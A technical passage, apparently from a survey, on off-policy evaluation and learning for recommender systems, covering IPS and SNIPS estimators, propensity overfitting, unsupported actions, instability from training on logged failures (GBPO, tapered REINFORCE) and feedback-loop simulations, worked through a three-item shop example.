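The gain from using the best baseline varies by case. For the equal-shares policy, using either the best baseline (15.3%) or the policy's value (12.3%) gives a standard error of 1.47 points, against 1.53 for plain IPS. On logs from ZOZOTOWN, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues measured average relative errors of 12.8% for IPS, 11.4% for doubly robust estimation, 11.1% for SNIPS and 10.8% for the best baseline. The last three figures have standard deviations of almost 4 points, so their order is very uncertain. In *Self-Normalized Off-Policy Estimators for Ranking*, London, Buchholz and colleagues had called self-normalisation the best balance of accuracy and practicality for rankings. Jeunen and Gupta still accept SNIPS as a convenient default for very small logs, and note that estimating the baseline from the same log introduces a bias of the same order as SNIPS's.

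### Choosing the policy with the best estimate

Training compares many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate, which favours policies whose estimates happen to be too high. Suppose 20 new policies are all truly worth 10.9%, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points. The highest of the 20 estimates will average about 18%.

Counterfactual risk minimisation, which Swaminathan and Joachims proposed in 2015, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. They proved a lower bound on the value of every policy in a class at once. For rewards between 0 and 1, it holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

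$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat V_M(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{18\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)\,Q}{n}} - \frac{15\,M\,Q}{n-1}$$

Here $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the sample variance of the capped, weighted rewards, and $Q$ grows with the logarithm of the size of the policy class and of $1/\gamma$. When the variance is small enough, as *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) notes, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. But the constants are large. For the always-C policy with a cap of 10, 1,000 entries and 95% confidence, the last term alone is about 80 percentage points, so the bound says nothing useful. The training method therefore keeps only the shape of the bound and maximises

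$$\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}$$

where validation on held-out data sets the strength $\lambda$. In the shop, without a cap, the penalty has the following effect on three policies:

| Policy | IPS estimate | Standard error | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 10.9% | 1.0 | 9.9% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Equal shares | 12.3% | 1.5 | 10.8% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
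| Always C | 15.0% | 3.8 | 11.2% | 7.3% | 3.5% |

A mild penalty selects the policy that always shows C, a stronger one selects equal shares, and the strongest keeps the incumbent. With ten times as much data, all three penalties select the policy that always shows C.

### Propensity overfitting

In a second 2015 paper, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, Swaminathan and Joachims identified an error that comes from the weights and can occur even when no reward is high by chance. Their example, restated here with rewards instead of losses, is like a shop that shows each of 1,000 customers one of its 1,000 products at random. Each customer has one ideal product, which earns a reward of 2, and every other product earns 1.

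A policy can memorise the log and give each customer the product the shop happened to show them. Its probability for each logged action is 1 and the propensity is 0.001, so every weight is 1,000. IPS values this policy at 1,000 or more, although no policy can earn more than 2. Subtracting 2 from every reward shouldn't change the ranking of policies, but it makes IPS favour policies that avoid the logged actions. All rewards are now 0 or −1, so a policy that avoids every logged action gets an estimate of 0, the highest possible value. Swaminathan and Joachims call this propensity overfitting. One can detect it from the average weight, which should be 1 but is 1,000 for the memorising policy and 0 for the avoiding one.

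SNIPS gives the memorising policy the average logged reward, about 1, because equal weights cancel. The reason a baseline helps becomes visible when one rearranges its formula, with $\bar w$ as the average weight:

$$\hat V_\beta(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) + \beta\,(1 - \bar w)$$

The objective now subtracts $\beta$ from a policy's score for every unit by which its average weight exceeds 1, and adds $\beta$ to the score of a policy that avoids the logged actions. If one of the 1,000 logged products was ideal, the average logged reward is 1.001. With $\beta = 1.001$, the memorising and avoiding policies both score 1.001. With $\beta = 0.9$, however, the memorising policy scores 102.

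During training, SNIPS and the baseline are two forms of the same correction. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues show that SNIPS, a baseline and doubly robust estimation with a constant prediction all lead to the same gradient when their constants match:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\nabla\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)}\,(r_i - \beta)$$

Unlike the SNIPS ratio, the baseline form splits into a sum over log entries. A model can therefore learn from small batches, which makes the baseline form easier to use with large logs.

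Swaminathan and Joachims tested self-normalisation on four labelled datasets. They trained a logging policy on 5% of the labels, used it to predict label sets for the training examples, and recorded only how many labels it got wrong. Self-normalisation kept the average weights of the trained policies between 0.82 and 0.98. Without it, they ranged from 1.2 to 5.4 when the losses were negative and from 0 to 0.27 when they were positive. The consequences were worst on a dataset with 22 possible labels per example. With positive losses, the uncorrected method got 17.3 of the 22 wrong, which is worse than guessing, while the self-normalised method got 2.1 wrong whether the losses were positive or negative. Without the variance penalty, the self-normalised method got 3.6 labels wrong, slightly more than the logging policy's 3.4.

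### Actions without data

Now suppose the catalogue includes an item D that the shop has never shown and that 30% of visitors would click. A policy that shows all four items equally often would earn 16.75%. The IPS estimate is 9.25%, because D contributes nothing. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the bias is exactly the reward the target policy would earn from the actions the logging policy never takes:

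$$\text{bias} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a \mid x)=0}\pi(a \mid x)\,r(x,a)\Big]$$

Here that is a quarter of 30%, or 7.5 points. A larger log would leave it unchanged.

IPS in effect treats the missing reward for D as zero. If a click scores 1 and no response scores 0, that is the lowest possible reward, so training will avoid D. If a click scores 0 and no response scores −1, zero is the highest possible reward. IPS then estimates a score of −0.85 for always showing C and 0 for always showing D, even if nobody would ever click on D. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the resulting loss can be as large as the range of rewards multiplied by the largest probability that any candidate policy gives to actions without support.

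SNIPS instead values the four-item policy at 12.3%, the average for A, B and C, as if D were just as good as the others. A policy that shows C 1% of the time and D 99% therefore gets a SNIPS estimate of 15%, which is C's click rate, regardless of how often visitors click on D. Self-normalisation thus prevents propensity overfitting only where the log has support. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes the same failure for continuous actions, where moving the policy beyond the range of the logged data shrinks the sum of the weights and so raises the estimate.

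Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to handle actions without support. The first is to forbid them, which removes the bias but prevents the new policy from ever choosing D, however strong the evidence from similar items. After several rounds of retraining, the system would also have to consult every earlier logging policy before each decision. The second is to fill in D's reward with a model's prediction, which leaves a bias as large as the model's error on D. The third is to limit the total probability that the new policy may give to actions without support. This probability is easy to measure because the average weight falls short of 1 by about that amount. In the four-item example, the average weight is 0.75. Sachdeva and colleagues found this limit particularly effective in their experiments, and it takes little computation.

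Support for C may not be enough either, since its ten exposures in a log of 100 entries may draw no clicks. A weight of 10 on a reward of zero is still zero, so IPS and SNIPS both estimate the always-C policy's value as zero. The sample variance is also zero, so the variance penalty is zero and doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the estimate. Doubly robust estimation may not help. If the model predicts a 12% click rate for C, the ten missing clicks lower the estimate by $10 \times 10 \times 0.12 / 100$, or exactly 12 points, to zero. Yet zero clicks in ten exposures are compatible, at the 95% level, with a click rate as high as 26%.

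### Missing and deterministic propensities

Training with IPS tends to remove the randomness that IPS depends on. The estimate is a weighted sum of the target policy's probabilities, so an unconstrained model maximizes it by always taking the same action in a given context. In the shop, that action is C. IPS can reach this policy in one round, whereas copying clicked exposures took five rounds to put C in the lead, but the next log will then contain no data on A or B.

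Many systems are deterministic from the start. In an advertising auction the ad with the highest score wins, so its propensity is 1 and every other ad's is 0. Yeom, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Determinism*, work out what this does to IPS when the new policy is deterministic as well. The weight is 1 wherever the two policies agree and 0 wherever they differ:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{\text{clicks where the policies agree}}{n} \;\le\; \frac{\text{all clicks}}{n}$$

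No new policy can ever score above the incumbent, however good it is.

Their remedy, built for the Korean company NAVER, treats competition in the auction as a source of randomness. From past auctions, they estimate how often the strongest rival score falls in the same narrow band as the ad's own score, given that it isn't lower. They use this estimate in place of the propensity under both policies. In a two-week A/B test of two click-prediction models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in click rate 92.9% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a simpler model of the prices. If there was one comparison a day, that would be 13 of 14 days compared with 11. The two methods had nearly the same average error.

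In a public auction simulator, the error in the predicted improvement was 355.5 percentage points with IPS, 20.4 with SNIPS and 4.9 with SNIPS and capped weights. All three methods correctly predicted that each of the six candidates would beat the incumbent, but because all six did, an estimator that always predicted an improvement would have done equally well on direction. The reweighted clicks still come only from ads that won their auctions.

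Rankings offer another source of chance, because people may click on any item in a list even if the list is fixed. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) replace the usual weight with the probability that a user clicks an item under the new policy, divided by the same probability under the old one. In their three-item example, IPS has a defined weight for only one of the six possible orders, while the click-based weights are 0.69, 0.78 and 2.4. The method is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy had some chance of a click under the old one, and if the reward after a click, such as a purchase, doesn't depend on the rest of the list. It also needs accurate ratios of click probabilities, which are difficult to estimate because the click model has to predict clicks on items in positions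 where they never appeared in the log.

If the logging policy was random but its probabilities were not recorded, one can estimate them from the log. Using these estimates can even give more accurate results than using the true probabilities. In the example where A got 680 exposures and C 120, dividing by the observed shares of 68%, 20% and 12% gives exactly 12.3%, because it corrects for C having appeared too often by chance. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) applied this idea to a sample of 57,619 entries from an advertising log and reported how much the confidence intervals shrank. The advantage disappears if the model of the logging policy omits something that influenced both the choice and the outcome.

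Logs often mix several policies. In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) studied tutoring software that assigns exercises without recording propensities. For each step in a student's sequence, they estimated the probability that a student of a given ability would receive an exercise of a given difficulty. One of their estimators divides by the average propensity over all steps, so an exercise that was rare at one step but common at another no longer gets a huge weight. They treat agreement among IPS, SNIPS, this pooled version and doubly robust estimation as a sign of reliability. This check is limited because all four use the same estimated propensities and could share the same error.

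In Meta's advertising system, auctions, filters, caches and business rules alter the ranking model's choices without leaving a record. Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IPS*, estimate the weights without any propensities. They first run each candidate policy on the logged contexts to see which ads it would choose. They then train a classifier to tell whether a pair $z$ of user and ad came from the log (class 0) or from candidate $j$. With equal numbers from each class, an ideal classifier's probabilities $q$ give the weight directly:

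$$w_j(z) = q(j \mid z)\,/\,q(0 \mid z)$$

Training a click model with these weights gives more emphasis to the pairs that the candidates would produce. The model then predicts each candidate's click rate. With high probability, the error in this prediction is at most the sum of three terms: the model's error on pairs that the log covers well, a sampling error, and the cold-start mass, which is the share of the candidate's choices that the log hardly covers. More data can reduce the first two terms but not the cold-start mass.

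In simulations where that share averaged 43%, the weighted click model picked the best candidate in 81% of trials, compared with 67% for an unweighted model and 60% for IPS with the same estimated weights. Adding a doubly robust correction raised this to 90%. Accuracy was lower on production traffic, where the corrected model picked the best of five candidates in 44% of subsamples and IPS did so in 24%, compared with 20% for guessing. The two leading candidates were almost tied, and their order reversed in 24 of 50 subsamples.

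Malmir and colleagues recommend an A/B test for such cases. Their general rule for large logs is to trust the offline choice only if twice the largest cold-start mass is below the loss in click rate that the operator can accept. This rule is very cautious. Even in the simulations with the most overlap, the mass averaged 12%, so the operator would have to accept a possible loss of at least 24 percentage points to trust the offline choice, although the measured loss was close to zero.

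### Pessimism and the pull of the old policy

A pessimistic method ranks policies by a lower bound on their value instead of the best estimate. Counterfactual risk minimisation is one example. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (Gupta, 2025) extends the approach to rankings and defines a new policy as safe if it performs at least as well as the production policy. Maximising a lower confidence bound guarantees this with high probability if users click as the method assumes. The thesis also presents proximal ranking policy optimisation, which keeps the guarantee without that assumption, even when users behave adversarially. Without any assumption about users, the only way to guarantee safety is to limit how far the new ranking departs from the old one.

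A more direct way to keep a policy close is to subtract a penalty for its distance from the logging policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the target policy's average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$. With penalty strength $\lambda$ and estimated rewards $\hat r$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,a)/\lambda}$$

This has the same form as the formula for image generators that retrain on the pictures users pick. If the shop knows the click rates and sets $\lambda$ to 0.05, C's share rises from 10% to 21% in one round. At 0.01 it rises to 87%. If the shop measures distance from the newest policy in each round, the changes accumulate, so five rounds at 0.05 also bring C to 87%. For items the shop already shows and can measure well, the penalty only slows improvement. D's share starts at zero and stays there for any $\lambda$, because the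 formula multiplies by the old probability.

Items that the shop rarely shows face a related problem. Suppose an unlucky log has led the shop to cut C's share from 10% to 1%. The standard error for always showing C, again with 1,000 entries, rises from 3.8 points to 12.2. At $\lambda = 1$, its score drops from 11.2% to 2.8%, far below the incumbent's, although visitors like C as much as before. The pessimistic method therefore favors keeping C's share low, which keeps the uncertainty high.

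In a feedback loop, optimistic errors are easier to correct than pessimistic ones. If the shop overrates an item and shows it widely, it loses clicks but can see the mistake in the next log. If it underrates an item and stops showing it, later logs will have no data to correct the error. A hospital or a lender may still prefer pessimism, since one bad policy can do serious harm before the data arrive. A shop with ten candidate items, where mistakes do little harm, has much less reason to. Whatever weights or penalties the shop chooses, it can get evidence about C or D only by showing them. An operator can plan for that. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) does so by choosing the propensities in advance to minimise the error of IPS.

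## Why training on logged failures can destabilise a model

Training on logged failures, meaning logged actions with a negative reward or advantage, can leave the model with no best fit. If the three-item shop scores its 109 clicks as +1 and its 891 no-responses as −1 and trains on both, pushing some item's probability closer to zero always improves the objective.

### A push that fades and a push that does not

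Most models give each item a score, the logit, and turn the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. For an item with probability $p$, a policy-gradient step on a success raises the logit by $1-p$, multiplied by the reward and the step size, and a step on a failure lowers it by the same amount. The upward push fades as a successful item's probability nears 100%, and its log-probability cannot exceed zero. But the downward push on a failing item grows as its probability falls, reaching 99.9% of its full strength at a probability of 0.001, and the log-probability has no lower limit.

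Binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, penalises a failure by $-\log(1-p)$, which pushes the logit down by only $p$, or 0.001 for an item with a one-in-a-thousand probability. Lowering that item's probability to one in a million takes about seven full-size steps under the policy gradient and about a million smaller steps under binary cross-entropy.

In on-policy training, the push against a failure weakens as the failure becomes less likely. A model seldom produces an output to which it gives a probability of 0.001, so the average push against that output is also scaled by about 0.001. A log contains the same failure however unlikely it has become under the new policy, so the push doesn't weaken in this way.

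When training lowers a failing item's logit, it raises the other logits by the same total amount. Each of the others gets a push in proportion to its item's current probability, so an item at 70% gets a push of 0.7 and one at 0.1% gets 0.001. Suppressing failures therefore mostly helps the items the model already favours.

In the shop, if training adjusts the three logits directly, starting from the logging policy, A's probability falls first, as it should. But B starts with twice C's probability and gains more from A's decline, so the model ends up always showing B. If the new model had started with A at 75%, B at 17% and C at 8%, training on the same log would have led it to always show A.

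The outputs of a neural network share parameters, so a large update that makes one output less likely also changes the probabilities of the others. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trained a Llama 3 language model on its own earlier solutions to school maths problems, scoring correct ones +1 and wrong ones −1. With the uncorrected policy gradient, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. By the end, most of the model's solutions had no readable answer.

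### When the old probability is unknown

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), two standard methods for training language models, are designed to prevent this by clipping. They multiply each push by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's. Once the ratio for a failure drops below a threshold, often 0.8, the push stops. For example, if the old policy gave an item a 10% probability and the new one gives it 0.1%, the ratio is 0.01 and the item gets no further push.

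Clipping only works if the old probability is known. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, that generates a video's identifier as a short sequence of codes, much as a language model generates words. Some of its training data came from an older multi-stage pipeline whose probabilities the team could not obtain. For those entries, the team set the old probability equal to the new model's current one. The ratio of new to old probability is then always 1, so clipping never applies, and a failure with a current probability of 0.001 still gets a push of 0.999.

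*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in language models trained without the old policy's probabilities. The loss multiplies each response's advantage by the response's current negative log-probability, so unlikely responses count for more. As a result, the contributions of successes and failures to the loss don't cancel, even when their advantages add up to zero.

Clipping can also fail when the old probability is known. If an action's probability has risen from 0.1% to 10%, the ratio is 100 and the push against a failure is 90. Dual-Clip PPO therefore ignores failures whose ratio exceeds a second threshold.

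### Gradient-bounded policy optimisation

The OneRec team's answer was gradient-bounded policy optimisation (GBPO). It removes the clipping and changes the denominator of the ratio. With $A$ as the advantage, $p$ as the current probability and $p_0$ as the old one, GBPO maximises

$$A\,\frac{p}{d}, \qquad d = \begin{cases}\max(p_0,\; p) & \text{for a success}\\ \max(p_0,\; 1-p) & \text{for a failure}\end{cases}$$

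and treats $d$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The size of the push on the logit is then

$$|A|\,\frac{p\,(1-p)}{d}$$

For a failure, $d$ is at least $1-p$, so the push is at most $|A|\,p$. For a success, $d$ is at least $p$, so the push is at most $|A|(1-p)$. These are the limits that binary cross-entropy would give. If the old probability is unknown and the team substitutes the current one, the downward pushes for an advantage of −1 are as follows:

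| Probability of the failing item | Policy gradient | Binary cross-entropy | GBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

GBPO removes the large pushes against items that are already unlikely. It doesn't strengthen the weak push against a failure that the model recommends 90% of the time. Binary cross-entropy would push nine times as hard there. GBPO can also slow the recovery of good items. If the old policy gave a successful item a probability of 10% and the new one gives it 0.1%, the upward push is only 0.01.

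The OneRec team also counted only explicit negative feedback, such as tapping "dislike", as a failure, and gave it an advantage of −1. It gave +1 to videos whose viewing time was in the top quarter among videos of similar length that the user had watched, and discarded the rest. This avoids treating an ambiguous lack of response as a rejection.

### Comparing GBPO with other methods

*Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GBPO with five clipping-based methods on three Amazon datasets and one from the games shop Steam. The experiments used two recommenders: TIGER, which generates an item's identifier code by code, and HSTU, which predicts the item directly. Both were first trained with supervision on customers' histories. For every customer, a recent copy of the model then generated 32 candidates, and a fixed teacher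 model ranked them. The top five received a reward of 1 and the rest received 0.

The failures in this study are therefore items that a teacher ranked low, and no customer saw them. The old probabilities were known and were out of date by at most one pass through the data, so the study doesn't test the case that the OneRec team designed GBPO for. The version used for TIGER also has a looser limit, because it computes one ratio for the whole identifier. With three codes, the limit on the push against a code with probability 0.001 is about 110 times as high as when each code has its own ratio.

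The table gives the hit rate, the share of customers whose next item was among the model's top ten, averaged over three runs.

| Recommender and data | Supervised start | GBPO | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER, Beauty | 6.8% | 7.8% | 7.6% (GSPO) |
| TIGER, Toys | 5.8% | 7.7% | 7.2% (GSPO) |
| TIGER, Sports | 3.9% | 4.8% | 4.4% (GSPO) |
| TIGER, Steam | 7.6% | 9.0% | 9.1% (GSPO) |
| HSTU, Beauty | 6.2% | 7.4% | 7.8% (Dual-Clip) |
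| HSTU, Toys | 5.4% | 7.1% | 7.6% (Dual-Clip) |
| HSTU, Sports | 3.0% | 4.5% | 4.6% (Dual-Clip) |

GSPO is a relative of GRPO that clips whole sequences instead of single codes. GBPO was the most accurate method on the Amazon data with TIGER, but not on Steam or with HSTU. Its stability advantage was much clearer. Zheng and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if its validation hit rate fell more than two percentage points below its previous best. None of the 21 GBPO runs collapsed, whereas 88 of the 105 runs with other methods did.

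The hit rates for collapsed runs come from the best version of the model before the collapse, so an operator who saves copies during training can still recover most of the benefit. Reinforcement learning may not be necessary when a teacher is available. In single runs on the Amazon data, training TIGER to match the teacher's scores never caused a collapse, and it beat GBPO on six of twelve accuracy measures.

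Zheng and colleagues tracked the size of the gradient from failures relative to that from successes. The ratio spiked when accuracy fell sharply or shortly before. The timing alone can't establish the cause, since a model that is already breaking down might produce the same spike. GPPO, a method that keeps a gradient for every entry, provides more direct evidence. It originally collapsed within the first pass through the data. When Zheng and colleagues multiplied its gradients from failures by 0.01, none of its nine HSTU runs collapsed, although two had numerical errors. Every TIGER run still collapsed.

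### Repulsion in a continuous space

The instability can be worse when a recommender outputs a point in a continuous space and the system shows the item that best matches it. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a system at Tencent, assuming that the policy is a normal distribution around the model's output. Training on a success pulls the output towards the logged item, with a pull that weakens as they get closer, while training on a failure pushes it away in proportion to the distance, so every step makes the next one larger. The paper calls this repulsive optimisation. If one failure increases the distance by 10% per update, 50 updates multiply it by about 117. With softmax probabilities, the push on the logit never exceeds 1, so the logit drifts steadily instead of exponentially.

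A later version of the paper works out when successes can hold the failures in check. Let $W_+$ and $W_-$ be the total weights of successes and failures, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ their average positions. The forces balance at

$$m^* = \frac{W_+\,m_+ - W_-\,m_-}{W_+ - W_-}$$

and this point is stable only if $W_+$ is larger. Suppose the successes lie at 1 and the failures at 0. With weights of 2 and 1, the model settles at 2, beyond any success in the log. This may be an improvement, since failures show which direction to move away from. With weights of 2 and 1.9, however, it settles at 20, where there are no data. If the failures outweigh the successes, the balance is unstable. A similar condition applies to softmax policies, and the shop violates it by 891 to 109.

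In a simulator with a log of mixed quality, the uncorrected policy gradient earned a reward of about 0.01, while imitating the log earned 0.34. Jiang, Huo and colleagues proposed keeping only the highest-reward entries and adding measures to stabilise training, which earned 0.37. When noise made up 90% of the log, their method earned 0.31 and imitation earned 0.27. They prove that filtering the log this way gives the highest average reward if no entry's weight may rise by more than a fixed factor. But in a separate test, the filter alone produced simulated revenue of 0.12, compared with 1.42 for the full method, so discarding failures does not guarantee stable training.

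In the shop, keeping the best 10.9% of entries would be the same as copying the clicked exposures. The later version of the paper instead gives a failure less weight as the policy moves away from it, so nearby failures still count. Jiang, Huo and colleagues acknowledge that distance alone cannot show whether a distant failure is obsolete or still informative.

### Giving successes and failures unequal weights

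In 2025, Arnal and colleagues proposed asymmetric REINFORCE, a variant of the basic policy-gradient method REINFORCE, for training language models on old outputs. As *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) explains, the method sets the baseline somewhat below the average reward. Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the weight of every logged action, whether or not it succeeded. This amounts to adding some imitation of the old policy, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

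The shop shows how much depends on the baseline. If a click scores 1 and a no-response 0, training on the log with baseline $b$ leads to shares proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,(r(a)-b)$, provided that $b$ is below every item's click rate:

| Baseline | A | B | C | Clicks per 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 22% | 14% | 111 |
| 5% | 59% | 24% | 17% | 113 |
| 9% | 37% | 32% | 32% | 122 |
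| 9.9% | 7% | 42% | 51% | 134 |

At a baseline of 10% or more, the fit no longer has a finite solution. With the average reward of 10.9% as the baseline, C's share correctly approaches 100%, but the logits never converge. Scoring clicks +1 and no-responses −1 has the same effect as a baseline of 50%, and training that starts from the logging policy then leads to always showing B.

A baseline just below 10% would therefore gain the most from one log while keeping the solution stable. But A's measured click rate has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the shop couldn't set the baseline that precisely and would need a wider margin.

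*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports that asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4% accuracy on seven sets of maths problems, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. Asymmetric REINFORCE did better on four sets and worse on the other three, which were all from competitions.

Le Roux and colleagues proposed tapered off-policy REINFORCE, which gives every success full weight and multiplies each failure by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, capped at 1. If a failure's probability falls from 10% to 0.1%, its weight drops to 0.01, while a success that has become equally unlikely still gets the full upward push. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective then has an upper limit. That limit disappears if failures keep any minimum weight, however small.

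The method requires the old probability. If the ratio is set to 1, as in OneRec's older pipeline, the method becomes the uncorrected policy gradient. GBPO can still limit the gradient in that case because its limit depends only on the current probability.

In the school maths experiments, the tapered method outperformed PPO and the uncorrected gradient. Ordinary importance weighting did as well as the tapered method at first, partly because the training software limited the size of each update. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and raised the share of failures to 60%, importance weighting left 31% of solutions without a readable answer, up from 12% before training, while the tapered method still improved the model.

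### The case for keeping failures

Training on successes alone was stable in Le Roux and colleagues' experiments but reached substantially lower accuracy. The best results came when successes made up 10% to 20% of the total weight, and performance dropped markedly above 50%. In a test over several rounds, the researchers kept one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for a random selection of solutions.

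These figures may not apply to recommendation, because a user who doesn't respond to an item may not dislike it, whereas a wrong answer to a maths problem is definitely wrong. At ZOZOTOWN's click rate of about 0.5%, each click would need about 22 times the weight of a no-response for clicks to make up 10% of the total weight.

But recommenders also need some negative evidence. A model that copies only clicked exposures ignores A's 630 no-responses. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Objectives for Sequential Recommender Systems* (2023) warns of this positive bias in models trained only on clicks and views. One remedy is to sample items the user has not interacted with and treat them as failures. In tests on two shopping datasets, *Supervised Advantage Actor-Critic for Recommender Systems* (2021) found that accuracy usually rose with the number of sampled items up to a point, then fell.

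Sampling failures in this way can penalise an item only because nobody has shown it to the user. Using only logged failures avoids that penalty but does little to help such an item. If the shop's model gives the never-shown item D a probability of 0.1%, each no-response to A raises D's logit by just 0.001.

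## Simulations that run the loop for many rounds

The formulas for the three-item shop treat each item separately, and most experiments on logged failures run for only one round. In a simulation, researchers can put a complete recommender into the loop and retrain it dozens of times without risk to real customers. But they have to invent the customers' behaviour, and many results depend on how the simulated customers choose.

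### The common design

In each round, a recommender gives every simulated user a short list of items, and a rule determines which ones the user chooses. The researchers add those choices to the log, retrain the model and start the next round. The first log may be random or come from a public dataset of real ratings or purchases.

Researchers usually measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of it. They often measure similarity between users with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two users' lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. They measure the breadth of a single user's list by its entropy, which is highest when the items are spread evenly over many categories. Accuracy is usually a hit rate on choices held out from training.

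Greater concentration does not always mean users are worse off. When the three-item shop copies clicked exposures, its Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.09 after five rounds, as C catches up with A. By round 20 it has risen to 0.65, almost the maximum for three items, because the shop now shows little except its best item. Similarity between users is ambiguous in the same way, since people with similar tastes should get similar lists.

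One way to resolve this is to compare the recommender with an ideal one based on every user's true tastes. No operator can build that ideal from a log, but researchers can build it in a simulation because they set the tastes themselves.

### Users with fixed tastes

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) included such an ideal recommender in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated 100 users, added ten new items per round, and averaged the results over ten random starts. Four of their six recommenders learned from data, using item popularity, item content, the choices of users' friends, or patterns across all users. The other two were the ideal recommender and one that ordered items at random.

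Each simulated user takes one item per round and never takes the same item twice. If $P_i$ is the part of item $i$'s value that the user can see in advance and $n_i$ is its position in the recommended order, the user takes the item with the highest

$$n_i^{-0.8}\,P_i$$

An item in second place must therefore look 1.7 times as valuable as the one in first place to be chosen, and an item in tenth place must look 6.3 times as valuable.

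Chaney and colleagues report that the loop made users behave more alike, both across the whole population and between users with similar tastes, and that more rounds of retraining strengthened the effect. Users did not benefit, and those who got less value from their choices had also become more like other users. Two recommenders could make users equally similar while distributing consumption across items very differently.

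Some of this follows from the choice rule. Tastes are fixed, so the simulation can only show changes in behaviour. Position influences choices so strongly that a recommender that gives everyone the same order will make their choices similar almost automatically. Users also know about 98% of each item's value in advance, with hardly any variation between items, so recommendations give them almost no new information and can help only by putting good items where their position doesn't count against them. Recommendations could be more useful in a shop where people know much less about the products.

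The random and ideal recommenders are good controls for these assumptions because they serve the same users. The comparison between training once and training repeatedly is weaker because it changes more than the retraining. In the single-training version, the model learned from 50 rounds without personal recommendations and then ran for 50 rounds. In the repeated version, it had only ten such rounds at the start, followed by 90 rounds with retraining. The retrained model therefore also started with less unbiased data and influenced users' choices for longer. Freezing a model after the same ten rounds would have isolated the effect of retraining.

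*Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) uses MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, to study how the loop amplifies popularity bias. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the same kind of offline simulation. Popular items gained exposure, the system recommended fewer different items overall, and users' recorded tastes shifted and became more alike. These effects were generally stronger for users in a minority group. Starting from real ratings gives the simulation a realistic spread of popularity, but users' reactions to later recommendations are still invented.

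### Correcting for exposure that accumulates

If exposure compounds from round to round, a correction that treats it as constant may become too weak. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *DPR*, start from the formula for copying clicked exposures. They estimate the accumulated exposure of item $i$ as

$$\gamma_i = \left(1 + \frac{n_i}{n_{\max}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of recorded interactions with the item, $n_{\max}$ is the number for the most popular item, and $\alpha$ represents how long the loop has been running. During training, the model compares an item the user took with one the user didn't take, and the method divides each score by that item's $\gamma$ first. A second component gives less weight to untaken items with high scores, because the user may simply never have seen them.

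The correction depends heavily on $\alpha$. The three-item shop recorded 70, 24 and 15 clicks for A, B and C. Dividing these by $\gamma$ still puts A first when $\alpha$ is 2, and puts B first when it is 4. When it is 6, the order is C, B, A, which is correct. The click counts don't show which value to use. Xu and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by testing accuracy on held-out interactions. The best value was 2 on a small shopping dataset and 4 on a set of 100,000 MovieLens ratings. But held-out interactions from an ordinary log have the same exposure bias as the training data.

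One simulation ran DPR and several other methods for 50 rounds with 200 users and 500 items. With the other methods, users had almost no new interactions after about 30 rounds. With DPR, they kept finding new items, and more of the recommendations came from the less popular 80% of the catalogue.

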